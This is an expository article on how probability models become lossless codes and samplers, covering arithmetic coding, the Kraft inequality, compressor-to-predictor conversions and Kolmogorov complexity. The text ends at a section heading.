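# Compression and generative modelling: why a good model of data is also a decoder, and how this connects to Kolmogorov complexity

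## Codes, probabilities and decoders: the background

Data compression stores data in fewer bits than their raw form occupies. Generative modelling builds a rule that assigns a probability to every possible data item and can produce new items. The two share most of their mathematics. A model that predicts data well can be used to store them in few bits, because likely items can take short codes and only unlikely ones need long codes. A decompressor that rebuilds data from few bits can also generate plausible new data if it is run on random bits instead of a stored file.

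Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, used the statistics of English to discuss both compressing text and generating it. He noted that telegraphy already saved time by giving the letter E a single dot and rare letters such as Q longer signals. To generate text, he picked a word at random from a book, opened another page, read until that word turned up, wrote down the word after it, and then searched for that one. The result was nonsense with passable stretches, such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". The same table of how often each word follows another could have been used to compress English text or to generate it.

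A larger and more disputed claim based on this link is that, by learning to compress images, audio, video and text, a system learns about the world that produced them.

### Encoders, decoders and serialized data

An encoder turns data into bits, and the matching decoder turns those bits back into data. The codelength of an item is the number of bits in its encoding. The decoder is the more basic of the two. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) define a code by its decoding function alone, a mapping from bit strings to data items. Encoding an item then means finding a string, preferably the shortest, that the decoder maps to it.

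Lossless compression, used in the ZIP and PNG formats, returns the exact original. Lossy compression, used in JPEG for photographs, returns an approximation, so it can use far fewer bits. No lossless code shortens everything, because fewer than 2^m bit strings are shorter than m bits, and so fewer than 2^m items can have codewords that short. Grünwald and Vitányi show that, as a result, any code shortens fewer than one in 1,024 of the bit strings of a given length by more than ten bits. Compressors are useful only because the files people keep are a tiny and very regular minority of the possible ones.

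Most codes work on strings of symbols, so an image or a recording must first be serialized, or written as an ordered string from which it can be rebuilt. An image becomes its pixel values, row by row. Sound becomes a list of samples, thousands per second, and video a list of frames, each written out like an image. For example, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses patches of 32 by 64 pixels from photographs, converted to greyscale and written as one byte per pixel, which gives strings of 2,048 bytes. The conversion discards the colours, so a lossless code applied afterwards restores the grey patch exactly but not the original photograph. Rounding a continuous signal to digits also loses information, though less of it.

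Writing an image as a sequence of pixels does not limit the probability distributions a model can express. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a string equals the probability of its first symbol, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The rule holds for any fixed order of the pixels, though some orders may be easier to learn than others. An autoregressive model, which predicts each symbol from the symbols before it, is therefore a complete generative model of images or sounds written as strings. Most large language models are autoregressive models of text.

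### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A receiver who gets several codewords in a row has to know where each one ends. Roos (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, gives the codewords 0, 1, 10 and 11 as an example of a code that fails, because the string 10 could stand for one symbol or two. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends. For example, if the letters A, B, C and D have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the string 110010 splits only into 110, 0 and 10, which decodes to CAB.

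Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all bit strings are gone. The Kraft inequality gives the exact limit. If the codewords of a prefix code have lengths L1, L2 and so on, then

2^-L1 + 2^-L2 + ... ≤ 1.

Roos proves this with coin flips. The code is a tree in which 0 means a left turn and 1 a right turn. A walk starts at the root, and a fair coin decides each turn until the walk reaches a codeword. The chance of reaching a given codeword of length L is 2^-L, because all L flips have to match it. Each walk ends at one codeword at most, so these chances add up to at most 1.

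Conversely, a prefix code exists for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality. We can build one by going through the lengths from shortest to longest and assigning each the leftmost free node at that depth. *Designing prefix-free codes*, from the Stanford Data Compression Class, uses a counting argument to explain why a node is always free. If the longest codeword has n bits, the tree has 2^n nodes at the bottom, and a codeword of length L uses up 2^(n-L) of them. The inequality keeps the total from exceeding 2^n.

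A receiver can also decode some codes that break the prefix condition, such as 0, 01, 011 and 0111, where every 0 marks the start of a new codeword. These codes save no bits over prefix codes because Kraft's inequality applies to them too, so anyone interested only in codelengths need only consider prefix codes. TU Berlin's *Prefix Codes and Kraft's Inequality* credits the inequality to Leon Kraft's 1949 master's thesis and its extension to all uniquely decodable codes to Brockway McMillan in 1956.

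The coin walk in the proof is a decoder running on random bits, and it outputs each item with probability 2^-L, where L is the item's codelength. Every prefix code therefore defines a generative model. Giving an item a 3-bit codeword means treating it as having probability 1/8, and conversely, an item of probability p should get a codeword of log2(1/p) bits. If the sum in the Kraft inequality is less than 1, some walks never reach a codeword. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, build a sampler of this type and also assign an output to those walks, so that each item appears with probability at least 2^-L.

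Shannon applied the four codewords above to a source that emits A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code averages 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 for a fixed-length code, and its output contains equal proportions of zeros and ones, like a series of fair coin flips. When the decoder is given fair coin flips, it produces letters in the same proportions as the source.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

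Entropy is the smallest average codelength possible for data from a known source. If the source emits item x with probability P(x), the ideal codelength of x is log2(1/P(x)), and the entropy is the average of that quantity:

H(P) = Σ P(x) log2(1/P(x)).

If a coin lands heads 3/4 of the time, the ideal codelength is log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits, for heads and 2 bits for tails. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits per toss.

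Now suppose that the person who designs the code believes the coin to be fair. The code spends 1 bit on each toss, whatever the outcome. This average cost, when data from source P meet a code built for model Q, is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log2(1/Q(x)).

The difference between cross-entropy and entropy is the KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because the model differs from the source. Here it is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits per toss, or 189 bits per thousand tosses. Stanford University's *Symbol Codes* derives the general rule that the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when P and Q are the same. A worse model needs more extra bits. If it has the bias backwards and expects heads only 1/4 of the time, the code uses 1.604 bits per toss, and the "compressed" file is longer than a plain list of zeros and ones.

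Howard (1994) points out in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* that inaccurate probabilities may enlarge a compressed file but never corrupt it, as long as the encoder uses only information the decoder also has. Because a wrong model affects only the length of the code, codelength is a convenient measure of how good a model is.

A codeword of 0.415 bits does not exist, of course, and a code that handles tosses one at a time must spend at least 1 bit on each. The remedy is to code several tosses together. The four codewords from before serve for pairs:

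| Two tosses | True probability | Codeword | Probability implied by the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 9/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 3/16 | 10 | 1/4 |
| tails, heads | 3/16 | 110 | 1/8 |
| tails, tails | 1/16 | 111 | 1/8 |

The average is 27/16 bits per pair, or 0.844 bits per toss, already close to the entropy of 0.811. The gap of 0.032 bits is the KL divergence, per toss, between the true probabilities and those that the codewords imply. Given fair coin flips as input, the same decoder produces heads 69% of the time. Longer blocks bring the implied probabilities closer to the true ones, which moves the average length toward 0.811 bits per toss and the share of heads among generated tosses toward 75%.

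Rounding matters less for larger alphabets. Roos finds that the letter frequencies of *Alice in Wonderland* have an entropy of 4.03 bits per character. A code that rounds each ideal length up to a whole number averages 4.60 bits, while one built by repeatedly splitting the alphabet into halves of nearly equal probability averages 4.07. In general, rounding loses less than one bit per codeword, so coding n symbols together reduces the loss to at most 1/n of a bit per symbol, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information Theory* (2010) shows. Arithmetic coding, which turns a model's predictions into a code, loses about two bits over an entire message.

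### Shannon's source coding theorem

By Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the entropy of the source, but some codes come arbitrarily close. The lower limit follows from the Kraft inequality and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. To show that codes can approach the limit, Shannon considered long messages. In a thousand tosses of the biased coin, nearly every sequence has around 750 heads, and a typical one has a probability of roughly 2^-811. There can be only about 2^811 such sequences, out of 2^1000 possible ones, so a code can number them using about 811 bits each and give longer codewords to the rest.

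The theorem assumes that the source is known and statistically uniform, meaning that any long stretch shows the same frequencies as any other. Coin tosses satisfy this, but nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences or photographs. Shannon estimated that about half of written English follows from the structure of the language, counting only regularities that extend over roughly eight letters; longer ones would raise the figure. The entropy of natural data is unknown, and a compressor's average codelength is only an upper estimate of it, which a better model may lower.

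The theorem also concerns averages over everything the source might emit, so it doesn't determine how far a single file can be compressed. Shannon discussed a machine that prints the digits of pi. It can produce only one message, so its entropy is zero and nothing needs to be sent, provided the receiver can build a second such machine. If that is impractical, the two parties may treat the digits as random and use log2(10), or about 3.32, bits for each. The number of bits sent therefore depends on what the sender and receiver know or choose to use. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and stops. Unlike entropy, it is defined for an individual string without reference to a source.

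### Training loss is codelength

In machine learning the source P is unknown, and a model Q with adjustable parameters takes its place. The usual training procedure for an autoregressive model looks at each symbol in the training data, notes the probability that the model gave to the symbol that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

log2(1/Q(next symbol | symbols so far)).

A model's loss on a symbol is log2(1/q), where q is the probability the model assigns to that symbol given the previous ones, and this is the symbol's ideal codelength. By the chain rule, the losses over a string add up to log2(1/Q(string)), the ideal codelength of the whole string, and the average loss over data from the source is the cross-entropy. If training raises the probability of the correct next word from 1/4 to 1/2, the loss on that word falls from 2 bits to 1, and a file coded with the model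 becomes one bit shorter. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the training objective of language models already maximizes compression, even if nobody intends to compress anything with them. Software often reports the loss in natural logarithms, which changes only the unit, so a loss of 2 in natural units is 2.89 bits.

Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between model and source, because the entropy depends on the source alone.

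The identity leaves out the bits needed to describe the model itself. A decoder needs the same model as the encoder, and a large language model takes up many gigabytes. A network could even memorise its training data and encode them in almost no bits, yet learn little that is useful for anything else. Researchers therefore either measure codelength on data the model has not seen or add the model's size to the total.

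### Kinds of evidence for the larger claim

It can be proved that better prediction gives shorter codes. But proof alone does not settle whether learning to compress is a way of learning about the world, and people who argue that it is rely on quite different kinds of support.

Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient autoregressive model whose cross-entropy lies within δ bits of the entropy yields an efficient compressor within δ + 2 bits. The result applies equally to coin tosses and photographs, so it doesn't determine how small δ is for any existing network. Theorems about codelength also don't include concepts like "knowledge". Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and connecting it to codelength takes a philosophical argument. Such an argument can show what follows if short descriptions of data tend to capture the causes of the data, but it can't establish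 that a particular model has found such a description.

If a working codec (an encoder and decoder that run on real files) restores a photograph exactly from a certain number of bits, then that many bits are enough, given that decoder. This conclusion does not depend on any theory about where photographs come from. However, the file size does not show which regularities the model exploited, and they might be shallow, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

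In controlled experiments, researchers vary how well a model compresses while holding other things fixed. This lets them test whether better compression causes better samples or more useful internal features, at least for the models and data they tried. Comparisons across trained language models cover a much wider range of abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and programming, but they show only correlations. A model that compresses text better usually also has more parameters and more training data, and either could explain its higher scores.

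## Proofs that a probability model can serve as a lossless code, and when the reverse holds

Coding coin tosses in longer blocks brings the average codelength per toss close to the entropy, but the table of codewords doubles with each added toss, reaching 2^1000 rows for a thousand tosses. Arithmetic coding is as efficient as coding the whole sequence as one block, but it needs no table. The encoder computes the codeword for just the sequence being sent, one symbol at a time, from the model's predictions, and a receiver with the same model can repeat those predictions to decode it.

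### Arithmetic coding on a three-pixel image

Suppose an image consists of three pixels in a row, each dark (0) or light (1). Under the model, the first pixel is light with probability 3/4, and each later pixel matches its left-hand neighbour with probability 3/4. The chain rule gives the probability of each of the eight possible images. For example, 111 has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/64, and 010 has probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

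The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each pixel, it splits the current interval into a left part for dark and a right part for light, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities, and keeps the part that matches the pixel. To encode 010, it first keeps the dark quarter, from 0 to 16/64. The second pixel is light, unlike its neighbour, so it has probability 1/4 and the encoder keeps the last quarter of that interval, from 12/64 to 16/64. The third pixel is dark, again with probability 1/4, which leaves the interval from 12/64 to 13/64. Each step multiplies the width by the probability of one pixel, so the final width equals the probability of the image.

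Since dark always goes to the left, the intervals of the eight images lie side by side in numerical order and exactly fill the range from 0 to 1. The last interval, from 37/64 to 1, belongs to 111.

Bits divide the same range by repeated halving. The codeword 1 stands for the upper half, 11 for the upper quarter, and a codeword of L bits for a cell of width 2^-L. The encoder sends the shortest codeword whose cell fits inside the image's interval. For 111, the upper half doesn't fit because it starts at 32/64, below the start of the interval, but the upper quarter does, so the code is 11. The interval for 010 is exactly one cell of width 1/64, so its codeword, 001100, has six bits.

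| Image | Probability | Interval, in 64ths | Ideal codelength in bits | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 9/64 | 0 to 9 | 2.83 | 000 |
| 001 | 3/64 | 9 to 12 | 4.42 | 00101 |
| 010 | 1/64 | 12 to 13 | 6 | 001100 |
| 011 | 3/64 | 13 to 16 | 4.42 | 00111 |
| 100 | 9/64 | 16 to 25 | 2.83 | 010 |
| 101 | 3/64 | 25 to 28 | 4.42 | 01101 |
| 110 | 9/64 | 28 to 37 | 2.83 | 0111 |
| 111 | 27/64 | 37 to 64 | 1.25 | 11 |

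The decoder goes through the same subdivisions. The codeword 11 stands for the cell from 48/64 to 1. This cell lies in the part for a light first pixel (16/64 to 1), then in the part for a light second pixel (28/64 to 1), and then in the part for a light third pixel (37/64 to 1), so the image is 111.

A single number inside the interval would also identify the image, but *Probabilistic analysis of arithmetic coding showing its robustness* (2025) points out that such a short codeword works only if the receiver knows its length in advance. For instance, 1/2 lies in the interval of 110, so the single bit 1 could stand for that image if nothing followed it. If the code for the next image began with another 1, the receiver would read 11 and decode 111. When the whole cell lies inside the interval, later bits cannot change which image is decoded.

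The encoder can start sending bits before it reaches the end of the image. Once the first pixel of 010 has confined the interval to the lowest quarter, every codeword that fits must begin with 00, so the encoder can send those two bits and rescale the interval. Rescaling keeps the numbers short enough for ordinary computer arithmetic. According to Delétang and colleagues, rounding in B-bit arithmetic adds on the order of n × 2^-B bits to a message of n symbols, which is roughly a quarter of a bit for a billion symbols at 32 bits.

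### At most two bits above the ideal

Arithmetic coding gives an item x a codeword of at most log2(1/Q(x)) + 2 bits, where Q(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. To prove this, let L be log2(1/Q(x)) rounded up to a whole number, plus 1. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so L is less than log2(1/Q(x)) + 2. A cell of L bits is at most half as wide as the item's interval. The midpoint of the interval is half the interval's width from either end, so the cell containing it lies inside the interval, and that cell's L bits can serve as the codeword.

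Mazor and colleagues define arithmetic coding by this midpoint rule. Choosing the shortest codeword whose cell fits in the interval never gives a longer codeword, and sometimes gives a shorter one. For 111, the midpoint rule gives 110, which is one bit longer than the codeword in the table. Both rules produce a prefix code. If one codeword were the beginning of another, its cell would contain the other's cell, but cells inside separate intervals cannot overlap.

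The bound holds for every single item, so it also holds on average over any source P, including one that the model describes badly:

average codelength ≤ Σ P(x) log2(1/Q(x)) + 2 = H(P) + KL(P‖Q) + 2.

The cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy and the divergence. If all eight images were equally common, the entropy would be 3 bits and the divergence 0.62 bits. The codewords in the table would then average 4.13 bits, within the guaranteed limit of 5.62.

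If the model is right, the entropy is 3 × 0.811 = 2.43 bits per image, but the codewords average 3.05 bits, slightly more than the three bits needed to write down the pixels directly. The best possible prefix code for these eight images, which can be found with an algorithm David Huffman published in 1952, averages 2.47 bits. Arithmetic coding is a poor choice for so small an image, but it adds overhead only once per message. A row of a thousand pixels that follow the same rule has an entropy of 811 bits. Arithmetic coding needs at most 813 bits on average, whereas Huffman's algorithm would have to list all 2^1000 possible rows. For the 2,048-byte image patches of Delétang and colleagues, two bits of overhead are about one part in 8,000 of the raw size.

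Some overhead is unavoidable because a source that almost always emits the same item has near-zero entropy, but that item still needs a codeword of at least one bit if the source can emit others. Mazor and colleagues note that no constant below 1 bit could bound the overhead for all sources.

The bound is also useless for items that the model gives probability zero, because their intervals have no width. One fix is to give such items very long codewords that end with the item written out in full. Designers of practical models avoid the problem by keeping every probability above zero.

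### Running the decoder on random bits

A sequence of fair coin flips, read as a binary fraction, picks a point uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The probability that the point falls in the interval for 111 is the interval's width, 27/64. An arithmetic decoder that receives these flips as input outputs the image whose interval contains the point, so it produces each image with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

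If the first three flips are 1, 0 and 1, the corresponding cell runs from 40/64 to 48/64. It lies entirely inside the interval of 111, so the decoder can output that image and stop. If the flips are 1, 0 and 0, the cell runs from 32/64 to 40/64 and straddles the border between 110 and 111, so the decoder needs more flips. On average, decoding takes 3.5 flips per image.

Te Sun Han and Mamoru Hoshi published this procedure in 1997 as the interval algorithm, and *Online Random Sampling with Real Probabilities* (2026) describes it as a method of arithmetic coding. According to *Efficient Online Random Sampling via Randomness Recycling* (2025), it needs on average at most three flips more than the entropy H for a sequence of any length. Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao showed that the best possible sampler needs between H and H + 2 flips on average, as Draper and Saad (2025) recall in *Efficient Rejection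 Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range*. For the three-pixel image, the minimum is 3.375 flips. Entropy thus sets the lower limit on both the bits needed to store typical data and the random bits needed to produce them.

In practice the probabilities are only approximately right. If a decoder stops after k coin flips and looks up the resulting point, the probability of each image is off by less than 2^-k. Exact sampling of long sequences requires numbers of unlimited precision, and the usual method of rounding the interval boundaries makes the samples slightly inaccurate. A continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a real scene, can never be sampled exactly. Devroye and Gravel (2015), in *Sampling with arbitrary precision*, prove a lower bound on the expected number of flips that depends on the accuracy required.

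A stricter decoder that accepts only the eight codewords in the table would be a worse sampler. It would output 111 with probability 1/4 instead of 27/64, and it would find no codeword for 21 of every 64 random strings. Everyday file formats are an extreme case. A ZIP file has to begin with certain marker bytes and contain a correct checksum, so an unzipping program would reject almost any random string. The sampler comes from the code inside such a format, without the marker bytes and checksum.

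Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, generalizes this to say that an ideal encoder turns real data into perfectly random bits, and the matching decoder turns random bits into data that look real. The claim about the encoder follows from Shannon's theorem. If the output had any statistical pattern, a second encoder could use it to shorten the output further, and the two together would compress the data below its entropy. The three-pixel code falls short of this ideal. It wastes 0.6 bits per image, and on images from the model, 59% of its output bits are ones, compared with 65% of the original pixels.

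*Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables Using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) calls arithmetic coding an "invertible sampler" because the decoder maps random bits to a sample and the encoder maps the sample back to the same bits. The paper also applies the term to asymmetric numeral systems, a newer method that has the same overhead of about two bits but decodes symbols in the reverse of the order they were encoded. The inversion is imperfect for short messages. For example, the bits 101 decode to the image 111, but the encoder turns that image into 11.

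A probability model can therefore serve as a decoder. Combined with the interval procedure, it turns a stored file back into the original item, and it turns random bits into new items, each with the probability the model assigns it. These samples are typical of the model, so they resemble real data only as far as the model does. Burfoot illustrates this with invented words from two models of English spelling. One predicts each letter from the letter before it, and the other includes further regularities, such as the rarity of words without vowels. The second model compresses English better and its words look more like English, but one of them is "sse", which shows that the model has missed the rule that English words do not begin with a double s.

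### The order of the pixels

The three-pixel code reads the image from left to right, but it could also read from right to left. Under the same model, the last pixel is light with probability 36/64. If it is light, the middle pixel is light with probability 30/36, and if both are light, the first is light with probability 27/30. The three fractions multiply to 27/64, the same probability for 111 as before. The ideal codelengths of the pixels are now 0.830, 0.263 and 0.152 bits instead of 0.415 each, but the total is 1.245 bits in both directions.

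The same is true of every item and every fixed order of its symbols because, by the chain rule, every way of factoring an item's probability multiplies out to the same value. Changing the order can affect only the rounding. For example, reading the image 100 from right to left gives it an interval that lines up less well with the grid of cells, so its codeword grows from three bits to four, which is still within the two-bit allowance.

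*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model's perplexity is the same whether the model processes text left to right, right to left or in a shuffled order, provided it has the correct conditional probabilities for that order. Perplexity rises and falls with the average codelength per token (a word or piece of a word). *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the corresponding point about the source, that the entropy per symbol of a long text is the same forwards and backwards.

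The proviso matters because a model that predicts from left to right does not directly give the probabilities for the opposite direction. Finding that the last pixel is light with probability 36/64 requires adding the probabilities of four images, and for a photograph the corresponding sum has far too many terms to compute. In practice, people train a separate model for each order.

### From an order-preserving compressor back to a predictor

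Arithmetic coding preserves order. If one image precedes another in numerical order, its interval lies further to the left and its codeword comes earlier in the dictionary order of bit strings. Mazor and colleagues call such a code monotone, and they prove that any monotone compressor that runs in polynomial time can be converted into a predictor. If the compressor's average codelength is within δ bits of the entropy, so is the predictor's cross-entropy. The extra two bits arise only when converting a model into a code.

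The eight codewords in the last column of the table are enough to show how the construction works, without the model or the intervals. The procedure draws six random bits, the length of the longest codeword. If the bits begin with a codeword, it outputs that codeword's image. Otherwise, it outputs the image whose codeword most closely precedes the random string in dictionary order. For example, strings that begin with 10 match no codeword, so they produce 110, whose codeword 0111 is the nearest one below them. Of the 64 possible strings, 10 produce 000, 10 produce 100, 20 produce 110, 16 produce 111, and 2 produce each of the remaining four images.

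Every string that begins with an image's codeword decodes to that image, so an image with a codeword of L bits has a probability of at least 2^-L in this new model. The model's loss on the image is therefore at most L. Averaging over the source gives the theorem's guarantee that the cross-entropy cannot exceed the average codelength.

We can predict the next pixel by counting strings. Of the 64 strings, 48 lead to an image with a light first pixel, which gives the correct probability of 3/4. Of those 48, 36 lead to a light second pixel, which is 3/4 again. But only 16 of these 36 lead to a light third pixel, which gives 4/9, well below the true 3/4. The codewords preserve the original model's probabilities only roughly. Even so, the recovered model's cross-entropy is 2.61 bits per image, less than the 3.05 bits the code uses.

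Counting the strings one by one is infeasible for real data, so the method needs monotonicity. All images that begin with the same pixels are neighbours in numerical order, and the code preserves order, so the random strings that lead to them form one unbroken run. The number of strings in the run depends only on where it starts and ends. Binary search finds each boundary by testing the middle string, checking whether its output lies before or after the boundary, discarding half of the strings, and repeating. With strings of k bits, this takes about k tests instead of 2^k. Decoding needs no separate program, because one can find the item for a codeword by encoding a guess and moving up or down according to whether the result is too small or too large.

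The theorem proves that a good monotone compressor can be turned into a good predictor, but the resulting predictor, though efficient in the theoretical sense, is too slow to be practical. For a greyscale patch of 2,048 bytes with a codeword of 8,000 bits, finding a single boundary takes about 8,000 decodings, each with up to 16,384 runs of the encoder, or up to about 130 million runs in all.

### One-way functions and compressors that yield no predictor

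Without monotonicity, the conversion can fail completely if one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Formally, an efficient algorithm computes f(x) from x, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. The standard candidate is multiplication, which *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) also gives as an example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be difficult.

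If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are efficient programs that stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin flips. Mazor and colleagues use one to build a source that is trivial to compress but nearly impossible to predict. The source draws a random n-bit seed, outputs the 2n bits that the generator makes from it, and then appends the seed. Each item has 3n bits but only n bits of entropy, because the seed determines the rest. The compressor achieves the shortest possible code by keeping only the seed, and the decoder runs the generator on it to restore the other 2n bits.

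A predictor that reads the item from the beginning reads the 2n generated bits first. These bits look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm, so the predictor's loss on each is close to 1 bit. Its total loss is at least about 2n bits, compared with n for the compressor, and the gap grows with the length of the data.

The proof is by contradiction. A predictor that did substantially better would have to give many of the generator's outputs a probability far above 2^-2n, the probability of each string under fair coin flips. Since probabilities add up to 1, it could do this for only a small fraction of all strings of that length. Checking whether the predictor's probability exceeds a threshold would then be an efficient test that separates generated strings from random ones, and by assumption no such test exists.

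The difficulty would disappear if the source wrote the seed first, because the predictor could encode the seed in n bits and then compute the rest without error. The ideal codelength is n bits in either order, but the order can be decisive for a predictor with limited computing time.

The decoder for this source is still a perfect generator, because it quickly turns n random bits into an item with exactly the right probability. We can also read off the probability of any complete item from its codelength, but we cannot compute the probability of the next bit halfway through an item. So every efficient decoder of a prefix code can generate data, but only some give an autoregressive model.

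The converse also holds, with a small technical change. It uses a weaker kind of one-way function, which may be hard to invert only for infinitely many input lengths and easy for others. If not even these functions exist, any efficient compressor, monotone or not, for data from an efficiently computable source can be used to construct a predictor that is nearly as good. Mazor and colleagues derive this from a 1989 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, with a small statistical error in the predictor.

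Most cryptographers expect one-way functions to exist, but nobody has proved that any particular function is one-way. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that this question was publicly still open in late November 2026, and that most computer scientists believed P and NP differ. Proving that they differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in typical ones.

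The source in this argument rules out a general theorem that would turn every good compressor into a good predictor. But it is highly artificial and resembles encrypted files far more than photographs or prose. Its existence does not show that ordinary images are hard to predict with a good compressor.

### A generator built from gzip

Delétang and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler conversion that works with any compressor. To predict the byte after a given string, they append each of the 256 possible bytes in turn, compress the result, and record how many bits this adds to the compressed length. A byte that adds d bits gets a weight proportional to 2^-d. Repeatedly sampling a byte according to these weights and appending it generates a continuation of any length.

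They applied the method to gzip, a general-purpose compressor, and Chinchilla 70B, a large language model trained mainly on text. Each received the left 250 pixels of every row in photographs 500 pixels wide and 290 high, then generated the right 250 one at a time, independently of the other rows. Judged by eye, neither produced a coherent picture. Chinchilla's completions began plausibly and deteriorated with distance from the given half, and gzip's were much noisier.

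Part of the problem is that gzip saves space mainly by replacing repeated stretches of bytes with short references to earlier occurrences. A reference saves space only when it replaces several bytes, but the generator compares single bytes, so a continuation that gzip could store in very few bits may get no advantage at its first byte. A gzip file also consists of whole bytes, so its length changes in steps of 8 bits. Many candidate bytes therefore get equal weights, and unequal weights differ by a factor of at least 256. Errors then build up because each badly chosen pixel becomes part of the data used to choose the next one.

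Rounding would hurt this method even with a much better compressor. Mazor and colleagues consider a source that emits independent symbols, 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Codelengths are whole numbers of bits, so the weights of the two symbols can only be equal or differ by a factor of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The closest available ratio is 2 to 1, which loses 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14 bits over a thousand symbols. Their construction derives every prediction from the probabilities of complete strings, so the code's imperfections add to the loss only once per string.

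They suggest that the need for monotonicity explains why predictors built from compressors have performed so much worse than compressors built from predictors. For gzip, this is at most a partial explanation. Its codelengths reflect little more than repeated byte strings and byte frequencies, so even a flawless conversion would yield a weak model of photographs. Delétang and colleagues caution that a good compression rate does not strictly guarantee good samples. Their experiment shows that an ordinary compressor can be converted into a predictor, and the quality of the result depends on both the compressor and the conversion.

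## Proofs about the shortest program: Kolmogorov complexity

Arithmetic coding needs a probability model that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. If the decoder is a general-purpose computer instead, the compressed file can be any program, and it can include its own model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. No decoding algorithm can rebuild x from fewer than K(x) bits, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer.

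### Large files with small programs

The Mandelbrot set is a shape with an endlessly detailed edge. To draw it, a program treats each pixel's position as a complex number c, starts with z = 0, and keeps replacing z with z² + c. The number of steps before z is more than 2 from zero determines the pixel's colour. A picture of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up 384 million bits, but a program that draws it needs only a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits.

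The binary digits of pi also look like coin flips, but a short program can calculate them. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the program's size is fixed except for the part that states how many digits to produce, which takes about log2 n bits for n digits, or 30 bits for a billion. Some values of n can be stated in even fewer bits. For the first 2^30 digits, the program can state n using only the number 30 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power.

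In both examples the decoder is an ordinary computer with nothing about fractals or circles built into it, and the compressed file is a program.

The formal definition fixes a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. U reads its program one bit at a time with no end marker, so the program itself has to determine where reading stops. This means no halting program can be the beginning of another, so the halting programs form a prefix code and satisfy the Kraft inequality. K(x) is the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

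Sometimes the program can also read a second string, y. The fewest bits a program then needs to produce x are called the conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y). If y is a photograph and x is its mirror image, K(x|y) is at most the length of a short mirroring program, even if K(x) is millions of bits.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed these ideas independently in the 1960s. Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in individual objects. In a passage reproduced in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004), he accepts Shannon's probabilistic definition for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubts that it can apply to a novel, which is not a random draw from any known set of novels.

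### The invariance theorem and its constant

The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that every string's complexity in one language is within C bits of its complexity in the other.

Take Lisp and Java. Someone can write a Lisp program that translates Java programs and runs them. If p is the shortest Java program for x, the translator followed by p is a Lisp program for x, so

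K_Lisp(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + length of the translator.

A translator in the opposite direction gives the reverse inequality, and C is the length of the longer translator. C does not depend on x, so its share of the total approaches zero as strings get longer and more complex.

For a single file, however, the constant can matter more than everything else. Suppose x is a photograph of 20 million bits. Define a machine V that prints this photograph if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as a program on U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with a 1 added to the front. On V, the photograph has a complexity of 1 bit. The theorem still holds, but C is enormous because a program that simulates V on U has to contain the photograph.

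V is contrived, but the theory has no rule that excludes it. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that statements like K(a) = b are "not very meaningful" and that the theory properly concerns strings of increasing length. Changing the language could also reverse a comparison between two files. If one file's shortest program is 3,000 bits shorter than the other's, switching to a language with C = 10,000 could make it the longer one. An inequality that holds "up to a constant" implies nothing about a single file, since the constant could be larger than the file.

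*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives this arbitrariness as one of two reasons we can't use the shortest program directly to learn from small samples. A claim about one file is definite only if people choose the machine before they see the file and count the decoder in the total. Some benchmarks do count the decoder. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports record sizes for a compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia that include the size of the program.

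### Most strings have no short program

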